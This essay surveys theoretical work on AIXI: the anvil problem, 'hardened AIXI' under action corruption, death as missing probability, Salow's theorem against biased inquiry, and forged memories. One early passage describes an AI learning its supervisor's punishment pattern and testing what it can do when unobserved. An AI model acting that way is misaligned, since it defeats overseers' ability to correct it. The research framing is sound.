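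One proposed remedy is to train AIXI to avoid danger. In Bensinger's dialogue, Xia cites Hutter's suggestion that a person watch AIXI and control its reward. Xia proposes lowering the reward whenever AIXI starts to do something dangerous, such as lifting the anvil, and argues that AIXI is so good at finding patterns that after eight dangers it should recognise a ninth. Bensinger answers that AIXI will find the pattern in the supervisor's behaviour instead, so it will expect no punishment for a danger that the supervisor overlooks. If it notices that a hand moves towards the reward button before each punishment, it will have a reason to test what happens when nobody is there. Mild punishments near the edge of a cliff also give it little reason to expect a permanent loss at the bottom, so it might jump to see whether there is a large reward down there.

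According to Wyeth, Hutter has always insisted in conversation that AIXI would not drop the anvil. For most of history people believed that their minds were immaterial souls, and they mostly got along well enough, so Hutter sees no reason why dualism should be fatal to AIXI. One objection is that people also feel pain, and those who cannot feel it often injure themselves badly. Wyeth answers that engineers can give a robot the equivalent of pain by having sensors lower its reward when its body is at risk. The agent can learn to avoid the signal long before it knows what the signal means. This is a sensible precaution, but it means that the reward signal is keeping AIXI safe, rather than its understanding of itself. The anvil objection has a weakness too, since nobody has proved that AIXI *would* destroy itself, only that there is no guarantee it would not.

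### When the robot does something else

Interfering with brains helped people learn that thinking depends on them. When a surgeon applies an electrode and the patient's behaviour changes, it is natural to conclude that behaviour has a physical cause. Wyeth and Hutter disagreed for some time about whether AIXI could make the same discovery, and eventually found that they had been assuming different things about how AIXI responds to an action it did not choose.

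AIXI's definition specifies what it does after any history it could have produced itself. If interference changes what its body does, the history may contain an action AIXI would never have taken, and the definition has to be extended to cover it. In the usual extension, AIXI adds the action its body carried out to the history, updates on the percept that followed, and plans the best course from there. Wyeth compares this to AIXI watching a friend play a video game badly and then taking over the controls. The friend's choice of bad moves is not evidence about the rules of the game.

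The agent learns nothing from the interference because, under Bayes' rule, the weight of an environment $\nu$ depends on $\nu(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})$, the probability of the percepts *given* the actions. No hypothesis assigns a probability to the actions themselves, so even a very surprising action is not evidence for or against any hypothesis.

Wyeth illustrates the result with an example suggested by Samuel Alexander. A robot is cleaning up the site of a nuclear disaster. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in the robot's computer and makes it misbehave. A robot running AIXI would keep going back into these rooms, planning each time to "just behave properly".

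To illustrate the problem with invented numbers, suppose that cleaning the room earns a reward of 1, knocking over a barrel of waste earns 0, and sweeping the corridor outside earns 0.6. In half of the robot's attempts to clean, the radiation makes it knock over the barrel instead. The last column of the table is for a modified agent that Wyeth and Hutter devised.

| Visit | Action chosen | Action carried out | Reward | Standard AIXI updates on | Modified agent updates on |
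|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clean | Clean | 1 | Clean, 1 | Clean, 1 |
| 2 | Clean | Knock | 0 | Knock, 0 | Clean, 0 |
| 3 | Clean | Knock | 0 | Knock, 0 | Clean, 0 |
| 4 | Clean | Clean | 1 | Clean, 1 | Clean, 1 |

Standard AIXI correctly learns that cleaning gives a reward of 1 and knocking over a barrel gives 0. It plans to clean on its next visit to the room and expects a reward of 1, so it prefers the room to the corridor. But it averages 0.5 in the room, less than it would have received in the corridor. After a thousand visits and about five hundred spilled barrels, it still expects a reward of 1 from the next visit.

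### An agent that recomputes its choices

The modified agent ignores its recorded actions. It keeps its percepts and works out, from the first step onwards, what it would have chosen:

$$a^*_t = \pi(a^*_{<t},\, e_{<t})$$

Here $\pi$ is AIXI's policy, with some fixed rule for breaking ties, and $a^*_{<t}$ denotes the choices the agent has already recomputed for earlier steps. The agent then acts as AIXI would on a history of these choices and the real percepts. In the example, that history has the robot choosing to clean on all four visits and getting rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. It learns that choosing to clean this room is rewarded about half the time, so it sweeps the corridor. Wyeth now calls this agent "hardened AIXI", after the practice of hardening electronics against radiation.

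Wyeth proved a theorem about how well it does. Let $\mu$ be the true environment, and let $f(a'_i \mid a'_{<i}\,a_i,\, e_{<i})$ be the probability that the body carries out $a'_i$ when the agent has chosen $a_i$. This probability may depend on everything the body has done and the agent has perceived so far. We can then define a second environment that contains the corruption:

$$\mu_f(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) = \sum_{a'_{1:t}} \mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a'_{1:t}) \prod_{i=1}^{t} f(a'_i \mid a'_{<i}\,a_i,\, e_{<i})$$

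In $\mu_f$ nothing interferes with the agent. It sends its chosen actions, and the environment swaps some of them for others before responding. If $\mu$ is a room in which cleaning always pays 1, then $\mu_f$ is a room in which cleaning pays 1 half the time. Write $\pi_h$ for the hardened agent's policy, $f \circ \pi_h$ for that policy after corruption, and $V$ for expected reward. It follows from the theorem that

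$$V_\mu^{\,f \circ \pi_h} = V_{\mu_f}^{\,\pi}$$

When its actions are corrupted, the hardened agent does exactly as well as ordinary AIXI does in an environment that contains the same corruption. The theorem is stronger than this, since it proves that the two agents have the same probability of receiving any given sequence of percepts. This is because both agents make the same choice after the same percepts, and the same $f$ then determines what happens to that choice.

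If $f$ is computable, AIXI can learn the corruption as it would any other fact about the environment. Wyeth concludes that the hardened agent deals with such corruption optimally. Here "optimally" can only mean as well as AIXI deals with anything else, because the theorem equates two agents without showing that either does well, and a dogmatic prior would handicap both equally.

Wyeth thinks the hardened agent would also avoid the anvil if engineers first let it study the physical world and tampered with its computer in small, reversible ways. The agent would find that magnets and probes stop its choices from taking effect, and that the laws of physics predict when this happens. A simple extrapolation suggests that an anvil would stop them permanently. The agent only has to learn that a damaged computer fails to carry out its choices, and it can learn this without believing that the computer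 *makes* them.

Christiano had the opposite worry. In *AIXI and Existential Despair*, he predicts that a physical approximation of AIXI would come to doubt that its decisions affected anything and would start behaving erratically. Once it knew enough physics, it could explain every movement of its body by the workings of its computer, without reference to its decisions. Only far-fetched hypotheses would then give it a reason to prefer one action to another. Wyeth replies that AIXI's hypotheses take its actions as input, so they don't have to predict them. As long as its body does what it chose, "my choice caused this" fits perfectly and is simpler than any account that has to derive the movement from physics. He adds that hypotheses on which its actions make no difference contribute the same amount to the value of every action, so they should cancel out. This second reply is less complete,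 because AIXI's choice would then depend on the remaining hypotheses, and Christiano feared that those would be the far-fetched ones.

### Do people remember their choices?

Hardened AIXI has perfect memory of its percepts but makes no use of any memory of its actions. Its reconstructed history is false as an account of what the robot's arm did, since it leaves out every spilled barrel. As an account of what the agent decided, it is true. (The barrels are not lost to the agent if it has a camera, because what it sees itself do is part of its percepts.)

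Wyeth suggests that people may resemble the hardened agent more than the standard one. We see our hands move and hear ourselves speak, but these are percepts, which either agent could have. If our real actions are the conscious decisions that come before the movements, it is less clear that we remember them. Psychologists have predicted some decisions before the person was aware of making them. Wyeth guesses that memory stores only what we perceive of our actions, and that we reconstruct the choice behind them later. He admits that the argument is far from rigorous. If he is right, a person who has acted out of character may sincerely remember a decision that never took place.

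He also describes limits to what hardening achieves. The theorem assumes that the agent can recompute its past choices exactly, but any real machine would run an approximation of AIXI that improved as it got more computing power. Such a machine might find that its earlier choices were poor and treat them as corrupted. It might then conclude that more computing power prevents corruption, and so discover indirectly that it can improve itself, though Wyeth has not been able to prove that this would happen. Hardened AIXI also learns about its physical nature only from interference with its actions, so seeing other computers might never lead it to suspect that it runs on one. Nor does it seem able to do anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that one exists as a particular kind of observer. And because the agent rebuilds its choices from its percepts, it needs an accurate record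 of them, which it would not have in an environment that can forge its memories.

An agent could instead predict its own actions along with its percepts. Wyeth now prefers this kind of design, which can learn about corruption without a special patch.

### Can AIXI expect to die?

Bensinger's claim that AIXI can never expect the anvil to kill it is too strong, because some of AIXI's hypotheses stop producing percepts.

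No procedure can pick out in advance all the programs that will keep producing percepts forever, so AIXI's mixture has to include programs that may stop. For such an environment, the probabilities of all possible next percepts can add up to less than one. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the probability of death:

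$$L_\nu(h, a) = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid h, a)$$

Here $h$ is the history so far and $a$ is the next action. If no percept arrives, the agent has nothing to respond to and never acts again. Replacing $\nu$ with the mixture $\xi$ gives AIXI's own estimate of its chance of dying at the next step.

Martin and colleagues prove that stopping is worth exactly as much as a state in which the reward is 0 forever, because the missing probability adds nothing to expected reward. In most theories of reinforcement learning, adding the same number to every reward doesn't change the agent's behavior. Here it can change whether the agent seeks or avoids death, because the value of death stays at 0. Death is the worst possible outcome if rewards run from 0 to 1 but the best if they run from −1 to 0, in which case an agent that knows its environment will choose certain death whenever it can.

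*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* gives a small example in which the effect is easy to compute. A safe action gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a probability of one half that the agent dies, ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Rewards at step $t$ are weighted by $2^{-t}$. Always taking the safe action is worth 1 and always taking the risky one is worth 2/3, so the safe action is better. Subtracting 3 from both rewards changes these values to −2 and −1/3, so the risky action becomes better.

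An agent that does not know its environment becomes more confident that it will survive the longer it does so. Suppose it gives equal weight to two worlds with the same percepts, one in which every step carries a 10% risk of death and one with no risk. Each step it survives multiplies the relative weight of the risky world by 0.9. After 44 steps that world has a weight of about 1%, whichever world the agent is in. Martin and colleagues call this counterintuitive, since more exposure to danger leads to more confidence in safety. The conclusion is still the right one to draw, because only about one agent in a hundred would survive 44 steps in the risky world. A survivor in the risky world has a false belief but not a delusion, because the only evidence against the belief would be its own death, which it could not observe.

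They also show that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the path it is following tends to zero, however dangerous the path. In their words, AIXI learns "that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal". If it believes that jumping off a cliff would kill it, for example, it never jumps, and so it never gets any evidence about whether the jump would be fatal.

Interpreting the shortfall as death is open to question. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, which Hutter also co-wrote, finds no strong argument that the shortfall tends to match a chance of dying. A program that stops may just have no more predictions to make. The missing probability would then represent ignorance, and an agent could handle it by considering every way of distributing it among possible futures and planning for the worst. When rewards are never negative and 0 is one of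 them, the worst future gives a reward of 0 forever, so the cautious agent behaves exactly as if it feared death. With rewards between −1 and 0, an agent that interprets the shortfall as death seeks it out, while one that interprets it as ignorance and plans for the worst avoids it.

Even if the shortfall does represent death, nothing connects it to the anvil. A program needs an extra rule to make the percepts stop when the anvil lands. If that rule takes twenty bits, the program starts with about a millionth of the weight of the same program without it. Both predict the same percepts until the anvil lands, so no earlier experience can change their relative weights. This is Bensinger's argument about simplicity, and it is stronger than his claim that AIXI cannot represent death at all. A comment below his post adds that a program that halts describes everything coming to an end, rather than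 a world that continues without AIXI.

### A delusion, a simplification or a gap?

The three tests for delusion and self-deception are whether a belief is false or unsupported, whether it persists when contrary evidence is available, and whether the agent brings it about for a purpose. Neither Wyeth nor Bensinger applies such tests to dualism, so this section's conclusion goes beyond their claims.

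Dualism could be called a delusion because a physical AIXI would act as if nothing could interfere with its reasoning, which is false, and no evidence would change this. It would keep the assumption even after scanner readings, brain surgery and five hundred spilled barrels. A commenter on Bensinger's post wrote that AIXI is "structurally unable to believe otherwise". Dualism would not be self-deception, however, because it serves none of AIXI's goals and reduces the robot's reward on every visit.

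Dualism can also be a harmless simplification, depending on the agent's surroundings. As long as the machine works and carries out every choice, a dualistic agent has no reason to expect different percepts from those an embedded agent would expect. Leike's chess program is an example. Hutter's point about people who believed in souls supports this view, and hardened AIXI strengthens it by coping with a good deal of interference while its hypotheses remain dualistic. But the standard agent has no way to notice when the simplification stops being harmless.

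On the third view, AIXI cannot express the relevant claim about itself, so it has no false belief about it. An agent with a dogmatic prior gives a high weight to "the lever leads to hell" and a low weight to the alternative, and pulling the lever once could reverse those weights. AIXI gives no weight to either "this computer makes my choices" or its denial. Instead, the planning rule assumes dualism, because it takes a maximum over every future action as though the agent were certain to be there, intact, to choose it.

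This last view describes dualism best, since AIXI has no belief on the subject that could be false. But the planning rule also produces forecasts, which can be false. The robot wrongly expects a reward of 1 from its next visit, even after a thousand visits' worth of contrary evidence, so this expectation is a delusion in the full sense. Hardened AIXI also cannot express where its choices come from, yet it correctly expects 0.5 and sweeps the corridor.

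## Can an ideal reasoner with perfect memory deceive itself on purpose?

The delusions described so far do not benefit AIXI. To deceive itself, AIXI would need a false or unsupported belief that serves one of its goals. Because it cannot misread its evidence, it would have to get that belief by choosing what evidence to collect.

A short theorem shows that a reasoner that uses Bayes' rule and forgets nothing cannot expect to raise its confidence in a claim by choosing which evidence to gather. In *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, Salow explains why somebody might try. He would love to know that his colleagues like him. If they don't, he would still rather believe that they do, because even doubting it would hurt his self-esteem and his working relationships. He might therefore talk mainly to people who are likely to think well of him and avoid the harsher blogs, which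 doesn't seem to require reasoning badly about anything he learns.

### The expected posterior equals the prior

Let $P(H)$ be the agent's prior probability for some hypothesis $H$, such as "my colleagues like me". The agent chooses an inquiry $a$, which will produce one of several results $e$. Before it starts, it can work out how probable each result is and what its posterior would be after seeing it. The expected posterior is the average of these posteriors, each weighted by the probability of its result:

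$$\sum_e P(e\mid a)\,P(H\mid e,a) = \sum_e P(e\mid a)\,\frac{P(H)\,P(e\mid H,a)}{P(e\mid a)} = P(H)\sum_e P(e\mid H,a) = P(H)$$

The first step uses Bayes' rule and assumes that choosing the inquiry is not itself evidence about $H$. The factor $P(e\mid a)$ then cancels. The last sum equals 1 because the inquiry must have some result if $H$ is true, even if that result is silence. The answer does not depend on $a$, so the expected posterior is the same whichever inquiry the agent chooses.

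Suppose the agent's prior that its colleagues like it is 0.6, and it asks a flattering friend whether they do. The friend says "they do" with probability 0.95 if they like the agent and 0.8 if they don't. The probability of hearing "they do" is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.89, and the posterior is then 0.57/0.89, or about 0.64. If the friend says anything else, which has probability 0.11, the posterior drops to 0.03/0.11, or about 0.27. The expected posterior is 0.57 + 0.03 = 0.6, the same as the prior.

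The agent could ask someone else instead. In the table below, the frank friend says "they do" with probability 0.95 if that is true and 0.1 if it is false, while the yes-man always says it.

| Whom the agent asks | Probability of "they do" | Posterior after "they do" | Posterior otherwise | Expected posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank friend | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Flattering friend | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
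| Yes-man | 1.00 | 0.60 | – | 0.60 |

The agent can choose evidence that is likely to move its belief a lot or a little, but it cannot expect any choice to raise or lower that belief on average. If it asks a more flattering friend for an opinion, it is more likely to hear something reassuring, but the reassurance raises its confidence less.

The theorem has different names in different fields. LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* emphasises that a high probability of weak evidence in one direction must balance a low probability of strong evidence in the other. Probability theorists say the agent's beliefs form a *martingale*, their term for a fair game, in which a player's expected winnings are always zero. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the intuition that anyone who expects further information to change their mind in a particular direction should have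 changed it already.

Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* that the expected posterior is the same whether the reasoner is about to make one more observation or 100 billion. In one of their examples, which can be applied to a coin, an analyst starts out undecided between two hypotheses: that the coin is fair, and that its chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Five heads in a row raise the probability of the second hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.84. Another head, which the analyst now thinks has an 80% chance, would raise it to 0.90, and a tail would lower it to 0.60. The analyst can therefore predict that the next toss will probably support the second hypothesis, but the expected posterior is still 0.84.

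### Why the theorem applies to AIXI

Salow writes about people and does not discuss AIXI, but the same calculation works for it. AIXI's hypotheses are environments, and $w(\nu\mid h)$ is the weight of environment $\nu$ after history $h$. If the agent takes action $a$ and receives percept $e$, the history becomes $hae$. Averaging over the percepts that might arrive gives

$$\sum_e \xi(e\mid h,a)\,w(\nu\mid hae) = w(\nu\mid h)\sum_e \nu(e\mid h,a) = w(\nu\mid h)\,\bigl(1-L_\nu(h,a)\bigr)$$

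Here $L_\nu(h,a)$ is the probability, according to $\nu$, that no further percept arrives. If $\nu$ never stops, this is zero and the expected weight equals the present one. If $\nu$ may stop, the sum falls short of the present weight by exactly $w(\nu\mid h)\,L_\nu(h,a)$, because it omits the case in which no percept arrives. Martin and colleagues include that case by adding a "death percept", which makes the probabilities sum to one.

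This case matters when the agent is estimating how safe it is. In the earlier example, one world is safe and the other carries a 10% risk of death at each step. The agent starts with equal weights on the two, so it has a 95% chance of surviving the first step. If it survives, the weight of the safe world rises to about 0.526. If it dies, an observer who saw this would give the safe world a weight of zero. The expected weight of the safe world is still 0.5. AIXI can therefore predict that it will be more confident of its safety if it survives, but this prediction leaves out the futures in which it dies, which are evidence against safety.

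The proof also assumed that choosing an inquiry is not evidence about the hypothesis. AIXI meets this condition because none of its hypotheses assigns a probability to AIXI's own actions. The cleaning robot could not learn from interference with its actions for the same reason. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) point out that the probability that the agent's policy chose the actions in a given history is the same in every environment, so it cancels in Bayes' rule.

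Other agents can learn about the world from their own actions. Wyeth and Hutter define a variant called *joint AIXI*, which predicts its own actions along with its percepts, so each action changes the weights of its hypotheses. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives the example of an embedded agent for which looking at cat pictures online may be a sign that the air in the room is bad.

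The theorem does not prevent an agent from making a claim true. AIXI can raise the probability that its colleagues will like it next year by being kind to them, which involves no deception. Armstrong and colleagues describe a less obvious case. A child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what a parent advises, and can ask only one parent. The child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", so it chooses its career by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process *riggable*. The theorem does not cover it because the parent's answer determines the child's career instead of reporting a fact that was already settled. If the child knew that its parents agreed, but not on what, asking either of them would be an ordinary inquiry whose result it could not control.

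### Salow's case against biased inquiry

Salow defines a biased inquiry in terms of the agent's evidence rather than its beliefs. His definition uses the average change, from the start of the inquiry to the end, in how strongly the agent's evidence supports a claim. The average is taken over the possible results, weighted by their probabilities given the agent's initial evidence. The inquiry is biased towards the claim if the average is positive, biased against it if negative, and unbiased if zero.

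The clearest example of a biased inquiry would be one that is guaranteed to yield evidence for the claim. A "no-lose" investigation, which might support the claim and cannot count against it, would also be biased. Salow wanted a definition that also covers subtler schemes, such as an inquiry that will very probably yield strong evidence for the claim and will otherwise yield weak evidence against it. For an ideal Bayesian, whose probabilities measure how well its evidence supports each claim, the theorem implies that every inquiry is unbiased.

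The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that people could bias their inquiries. In 2011 he suggested that someone trying to believe in God might read books by believers and avoid books by atheists. This would reduce her risk of finding good reasons for disbelief, and she could still respond rationally to every reason she came across.

Salow replies that what a fact supports depends on what the reader already knows, including how someone selected the facts she sees. He compares her to a juror who has just heard a compelling case from the prosecution. The juror knew that the prosecution would present only incriminating facts, and these were no more damning than she expected, so she should keep an open mind. If the defence is then weaker than she expected, she should conclude that the defendant is probably guilty, even though everything the defence said was in his favour.

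Choosing a creationist book over a biology textbook works the same way. The reader expects the book to contain facts that are hard for evolutionary theory to explain, and her present opinion should already allow for them. If the facts are easier to explain than she expected, she should finish the book *more* confident of evolution. The book can lower her confidence only if it is more persuasive than she expected, and she has no reason to think this is particularly likely.

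Salow concedes that people often give too little weight to how others have selected the evidence they receive, so Parfit's method might well change what they believe. But it would work by exploiting their failure to respond to their total evidence, whereas Parfit's reader was supposed to remain rational throughout.

Help from someone who knows the truth does not solve the problem. Suppose a loyal friend agrees to tell you if you are popular and to say nothing if you are not. You would then learn from his silence that you are unpopular. Fishing for compliments fails for the same reason, though less completely. The more obvious the hint, the less a compliment means and the more its absence hurts. Salow thinks hinting would be pointless if people weren't so good at forgetting how hard they had tried and how often they had failed. In his doctoral thesis, *Access and anticipation* (2015), he calls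 attempts at biased inquiry "self-undermining".

He admits that these examples do not rule out a cleverer scheme. The theorem rules one out for ideal Bayesians, while the examples help explain why the result also seems right for people who never calculate a probability.

Salow sets aside three ways of influencing one's own beliefs that do not count as biased inquiry in his sense:

- *Known irrationality.* Someone who knows that she trusts well-printed text could print the case for a claim in a clean, bold font and the case against it in Comic Sans. This might change her belief, but not the evidence she receives.
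- *Actions that are themselves evidence.* A person who takes up smoking gains evidence that she will develop lung cancer. There is nothing odd about her method of inquiry, because the evidence comes from what she has done.
- *Expected loss of information.* Someone could ask a friend to tell her in a year's time that she is popular, knowing that by then she will have forgotten making the request.

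He also leaves open whether someone could bias an inquiry that involves only thinking and no new evidence. AIXI has no need for such an inquiry, because it already knows everything that follows from its evidence.

### What an ideal reasoner can still do

Under the theorem, an agent can still decline to inquire. Salow gives the example of a person who would want to know that he was healthy, but would rather stay ignorant if he had a fatal illness. Suppose an ideal reasoner with the same preferences assigns probability 0.95 to being healthy. A perfectly accurate scan would raise this probability to 1 with probability 0.95 and lower it to 0 with probability 0.05. If the agent refuses the scan, its probability of being healthy stays at 0.95.

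By the three tests set out earlier, refusing the scan can be self-deception. If the agent is ill, its belief is false, the belief persists although contrary evidence is available, and the agent has kept it for comfort. An ideal reasoner can therefore deceive itself in a limited sense, by protecting a convenient belief that happens to be false. But refusing the scan does not strengthen the belief, which the agent's evidence supported all along.

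AIXI would have little reason to refuse information, since it uses information to gain later reward and a comforting belief earns it nothing. Nothing in its environment can read its beliefs, so if appearing confident earned a reward, AIXI could appear confident while remaining uncertain. It might still avoid information if the reward for not looking were large enough.

Another option is to keep inquiring until the answer is pleasing and then stop. Salow, following Thomas Kelly, imagines someone who wants only to be at least 0.9 confident that he is popular. If he falls short, he does not care whether he ends up at 0.3 or 0.7. He can improve his chances of reaching 0.9 by collecting evidence until his confidence first gets there and then refusing to hear any more.

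The theorem limits how often this can succeed. Let $s$ be the probability that an agent with a prior of 0.6 ever reaches 0.9. When it succeeds, its final probability is at least 0.9, and when it fails, its final probability is at least 0. The average must still be 0.6, so

$$0.6 \ge 0.9\,s + 0\,(1-s), \quad\text{that is,}\quad s \le \frac{0.6}{0.9} = \frac{2}{3}$$

An agent with a prior of 0.6 has at most a 2/3 chance of reaching a posterior of 0.9, and some inquiries reach this limit. According to *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (2020), a single agent can get any spread of posteriors that averages to its prior, given the right source of information. Here, that source could be a friend who always says "they do" if it is true and says it one time in six if it is false. The agent hears "they do" with probability 0.6 + 0.4/6 = 2/3, and its posterior is then exactly 0.9. If it doesn't hear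 "they do", its posterior is 0.

Repeated flattery can get almost as far. Suppose the agent can ask any number of friends like the flatterer in the table, whose answers are independent given the truth. Eleven reassurances in a row would raise its probability that its colleagues like it from 0.6 to 0.91. If a friend doesn't reassure it, the agent can keep asking, and later reassurances may make up for the setback. With no limit on how many friends it asks, it would reach its target about 66% of the time. In the remaining cases its colleagues don't like it, and its probability that they do falls towards zero as it keeps asking.

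A stopping rule can be less effective at producing evidence for a chosen conclusion than it seems. Salow considers someone who knows that a coin is either fair or biased towards heads, and who decides to toss it until heads are ahead. Heads are certain to take the lead eventually, but a lead of one head is not always evidence of bias. Suppose the biased coin would land heads 60% of the time. If the first toss is a head, this favours bias by 1.2 to 1. If heads first take the lead after 50 heads and 49 tails, the record favours fairness by about six to one, because a biased coin would probably have produced more heads. With these numbers, the evidence favours bias only if the tossing ends within nine tosses, and then only weakly.

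Finally, the agent can still be wrong, because the theorem rules out only a planned shift in expected belief. If the agent starts with a bad prior, as AIXI does when it has a dogmatic one, its expected posterior is just as bad. A good prior does not prevent error either. In the case of the flattering friend, if the colleagues dislike the agent, there is an 80% chance that its belief that they like it will rise from 0.6 to 0.64.

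The theorem's average uses the agent's own probabilities, so an observer who knows more will expect a different average. *Posterior Probabilities* (2022) shows that an observer who knows the truth expects the agent's belief in it to rise or stay the same. For example, an observer who knows that the colleagues dislike the agent would expect the agent's probability that they like it to fall from 0.6 to about 0.57 after it asks the flatterer. Even a flatterer will therefore move an ideal reasoner slightly towards the truth on average.

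### What the theorem assumes

AIXI satisfies every assumption of the theorem by definition, but a physical agent could violate any of them:

- *Intact memory.* The agent's posterior takes account of everything it has learned, including how it set up the inquiry.
- *One undivided reasoner.* Whatever chooses the inquiry also interprets the result, and has the same information when it does so.
- *Access to its own evidence.* The agent can tell which result it has received, so that it recognises a friend's silence as an answer. Salow argues formally that biased inquiry becomes possible once this assumption fails.
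- *Correct updating, and a correct model of it.* The agent applies Bayes' rule and knows that it will. If it expected to misuse the rule, it could plan around the mistake, as the reader with the two fonts does. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests language models for failures of this kind by checking whether their initial beliefs predict which way their beliefs will move.
- *Actions that carry no evidence.* The agent's choice of inquiry does not change the probability of the hypothesis. If it did, the expected posterior would equal $P(H\mid a)$ instead of $P(H)$, and the agent could raise it by choosing a different $a$.

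## What can an agent trust when its memory can be altered?

The theorem about expected posteriors assumes an intact memory, which AIXI has by definition. A physical agent stores its memory in the world, where other things can change it. A car accident may cause amnesia, and hypnosis or suggestion may implant a false memory. In 2012, Orseau and Ring asked whether even an agent with unlimited computing power could tell that its memory had changed.

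In this model, the environment's output after each action becomes the agent's entire memory at the next step, so $m_{t+1} = o_t$. An ordinary environment would copy the old record and add the latest action and observation, but the model does not require this. The environment cannot change the agent's program. The agent does not consider that its memory may have been altered, and chooses its actions from the record as AIXI would from a true history.

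A record that meets the conditions for perfect memory, with no step missing and no entry changed, is *true*. Any other record is *counterfeit*.

### Would I have done that?

A deterministic agent always does the same thing after the same history, so it can check its record by asking whether it would have taken the actions listed there. Orseau and Ring call a record *policy-consistent* if it passes this check:

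$$\dot a_{1:k} = \pi(\dot o_{<k})$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, and the dots mark recorded actions and observations that may not be genuine. Hardened AIXI recomputes its past choices in the same way, but does so to detect tampering. If the record shows the agent pressing a button where its policy would have pulled a lever, the record must be counterfeit. The check can also expose a forged observation, if the agent would have responded to it with a different action from the one recorded.

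Passing the check proves much less. Orseau and Ring describe an environment that lets the agent act normally for $N$ steps, where $N$ is greater than 2. It then deletes all but the first $N/2 + 1$ new pairs from the record and changes the last remaining observation, so only half of the new pairs survive unchanged. The environment then repeats the process.

With $N = 4$, the environment deletes the fourth pair and changes the third observation. Take the earlier agent that pulls a lever until it first fails to pay and then switches to a button, and suppose that the lever really pays every time:

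| Step | What happened | What the agent remembers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pulled, paid | Pulled, paid |
| 2 | Pulled, paid | Pulled, paid |
| 3 | Pulled, paid | Pulled, not paid |
| 4 | Pulled, paid | – |

Every action left in the record is one the agent would have taken, because each still follows the observations that led to it. The false observation comes last, so no recorded action responds to it. If the environment had kept the fourth pair, the agent would have seen in its record that it pulled the lever after a failure, which it never does.

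Since a single unrewarded pull rules out Steady, the forged observation permanently eliminates the true hypothesis. The agent switches to the button and gets a reward of 0.7 per step, while the lever would have given it 1.

Orseau and Ring prove that this method works against any deterministic policy, and that the number of alterations can grow in proportion to time. If the cuts take no time, an agent that has run for 400 steps with $N = 4$ will remember 300 of them. A hundred of its remembered observations will be false, but every recorded action will pass the check.

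They add that such an environment may extract more information from the agent than the agent can detect. It can show the agent one observation, record the response, erase the exchange from the agent's memory, and then try another observation.

The environment can steer an agent's belief just by deleting memories. Suppose the lever is really Coin, which pays half the time, and the environment immediately deletes every unpaid pull. The agent then has the same record as before the pull, so it pulls again. Its weight for Steady rises with every paid pull and can never fall. The theorem rules out this kind of "no-lose" investigation for an agent with an intact memory, but here the environment conducts it. This connection to the theorem is an inference; Orseau and Ring do not discuss it. The agent expects no drift in its belief because it assumes its record is complete. If it knew about the deletions,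 five remembered payments would not help it distinguish the levers, since either would produce them eventually. If it also knew that ten steps had passed, it could conclude that the lever was Coin.

### Agents with a reliable clock

An agent with a trustworthy clock could detect that the environment had shortened its record by comparing the number of steps it remembers with the number that have passed. Orseau and Ring call a record *watch-consistent* if the two numbers match. To fool an agent with a clock, the environment has to invent the missing steps, which requires predicting the actions the agent would have taken in them.

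Orseau and Ring prove their results about agents without clocks. For agents with clocks they offer only informal "statements" with supporting arguments.

An environment can alter the prediction-seeking agent's record infinitely many times, even if the agent has a clock. In a world that always shows 0, or one that always shows 1, the agent soon predicts every observation correctly, and its behaviour settles into a pattern that a program can compute. Its actions before that point form a finite list, which the environment's program can include. The environment can therefore imitate the first world until the agent's behaviour has settled, and then alternate between the records the agent would have in the two worlds. The agent then remembers seeing only 0s at one step and only 1s at the next. Each record has the length the clock implies and contains the actions the agent would have taken in that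 world.

The same argument applies to reward-seeking agents such as AIXI, which stop exploring in some environments and become predictable. A designer could make the agent explore more, but an agent that must spend an ever larger share of its time collecting rewards still has to follow a computable strategy most of the time. If the environment can predict when the agent will do so, it can still forge the record. Encrypting the record wouldn't reliably help either, because the agent can do that only if the environment lets it write to its memory, and many environments don't.

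The knowledge-seeking agent, which also resisted the delusion box, seems harder to fool. Orseau and Ring argue that an environment can alter the agent's record only finitely many times without failing either the action check or the clock. If an environment could always predict the agent's next action, a rival environment could behave identically after the predicted actions and differently after any others. The agent would never take an action that told the two apart. But an earlier theorem implies that it eventually does tell such environments apart. Its actions therefore cannot be predictable, so an environment cannot invent a convincing record of them.

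Orseau and Ring point out a gap in this argument, which is that the environment might be able to turn the existing record into a different one that also passes the check, without predicting anything. Swapping every 0 for a 1 would not work, since the agent's first action is always the same, but they have not ruled out other transformations. The earlier theorem also concerns an agent whose memory is intact, so applying it to one whose memory has already been altered requires further argument.

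### Acting at random

An agent that knew it was vulnerable in this way might try to be less predictable. Orseau and Ring prove that in some environments an agent that picks its actions at random does better than any deterministic agent.

The environment gives no reward for the first two steps and sets the agent's memory to $o_0$ after each. It separately stores the agent's action at step 2 and compares each new action with it from step 3 onwards. If the actions match, the agent gets no reward and its memory becomes $o_0$ again. If they differ, the agent gets a reward of 1.

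A deterministic agent with memory $o_0$ always does the same thing. It therefore repeats its step 2 action at step 3, gets nothing, finds itself with memory $o_0$ again, and continues like this forever. An agent that picks at random among $|A|$ equally likely actions repeats the step 2 action with probability $1/|A|$, so its average reward tends to

$$1 - \frac{1}{|A|}$$

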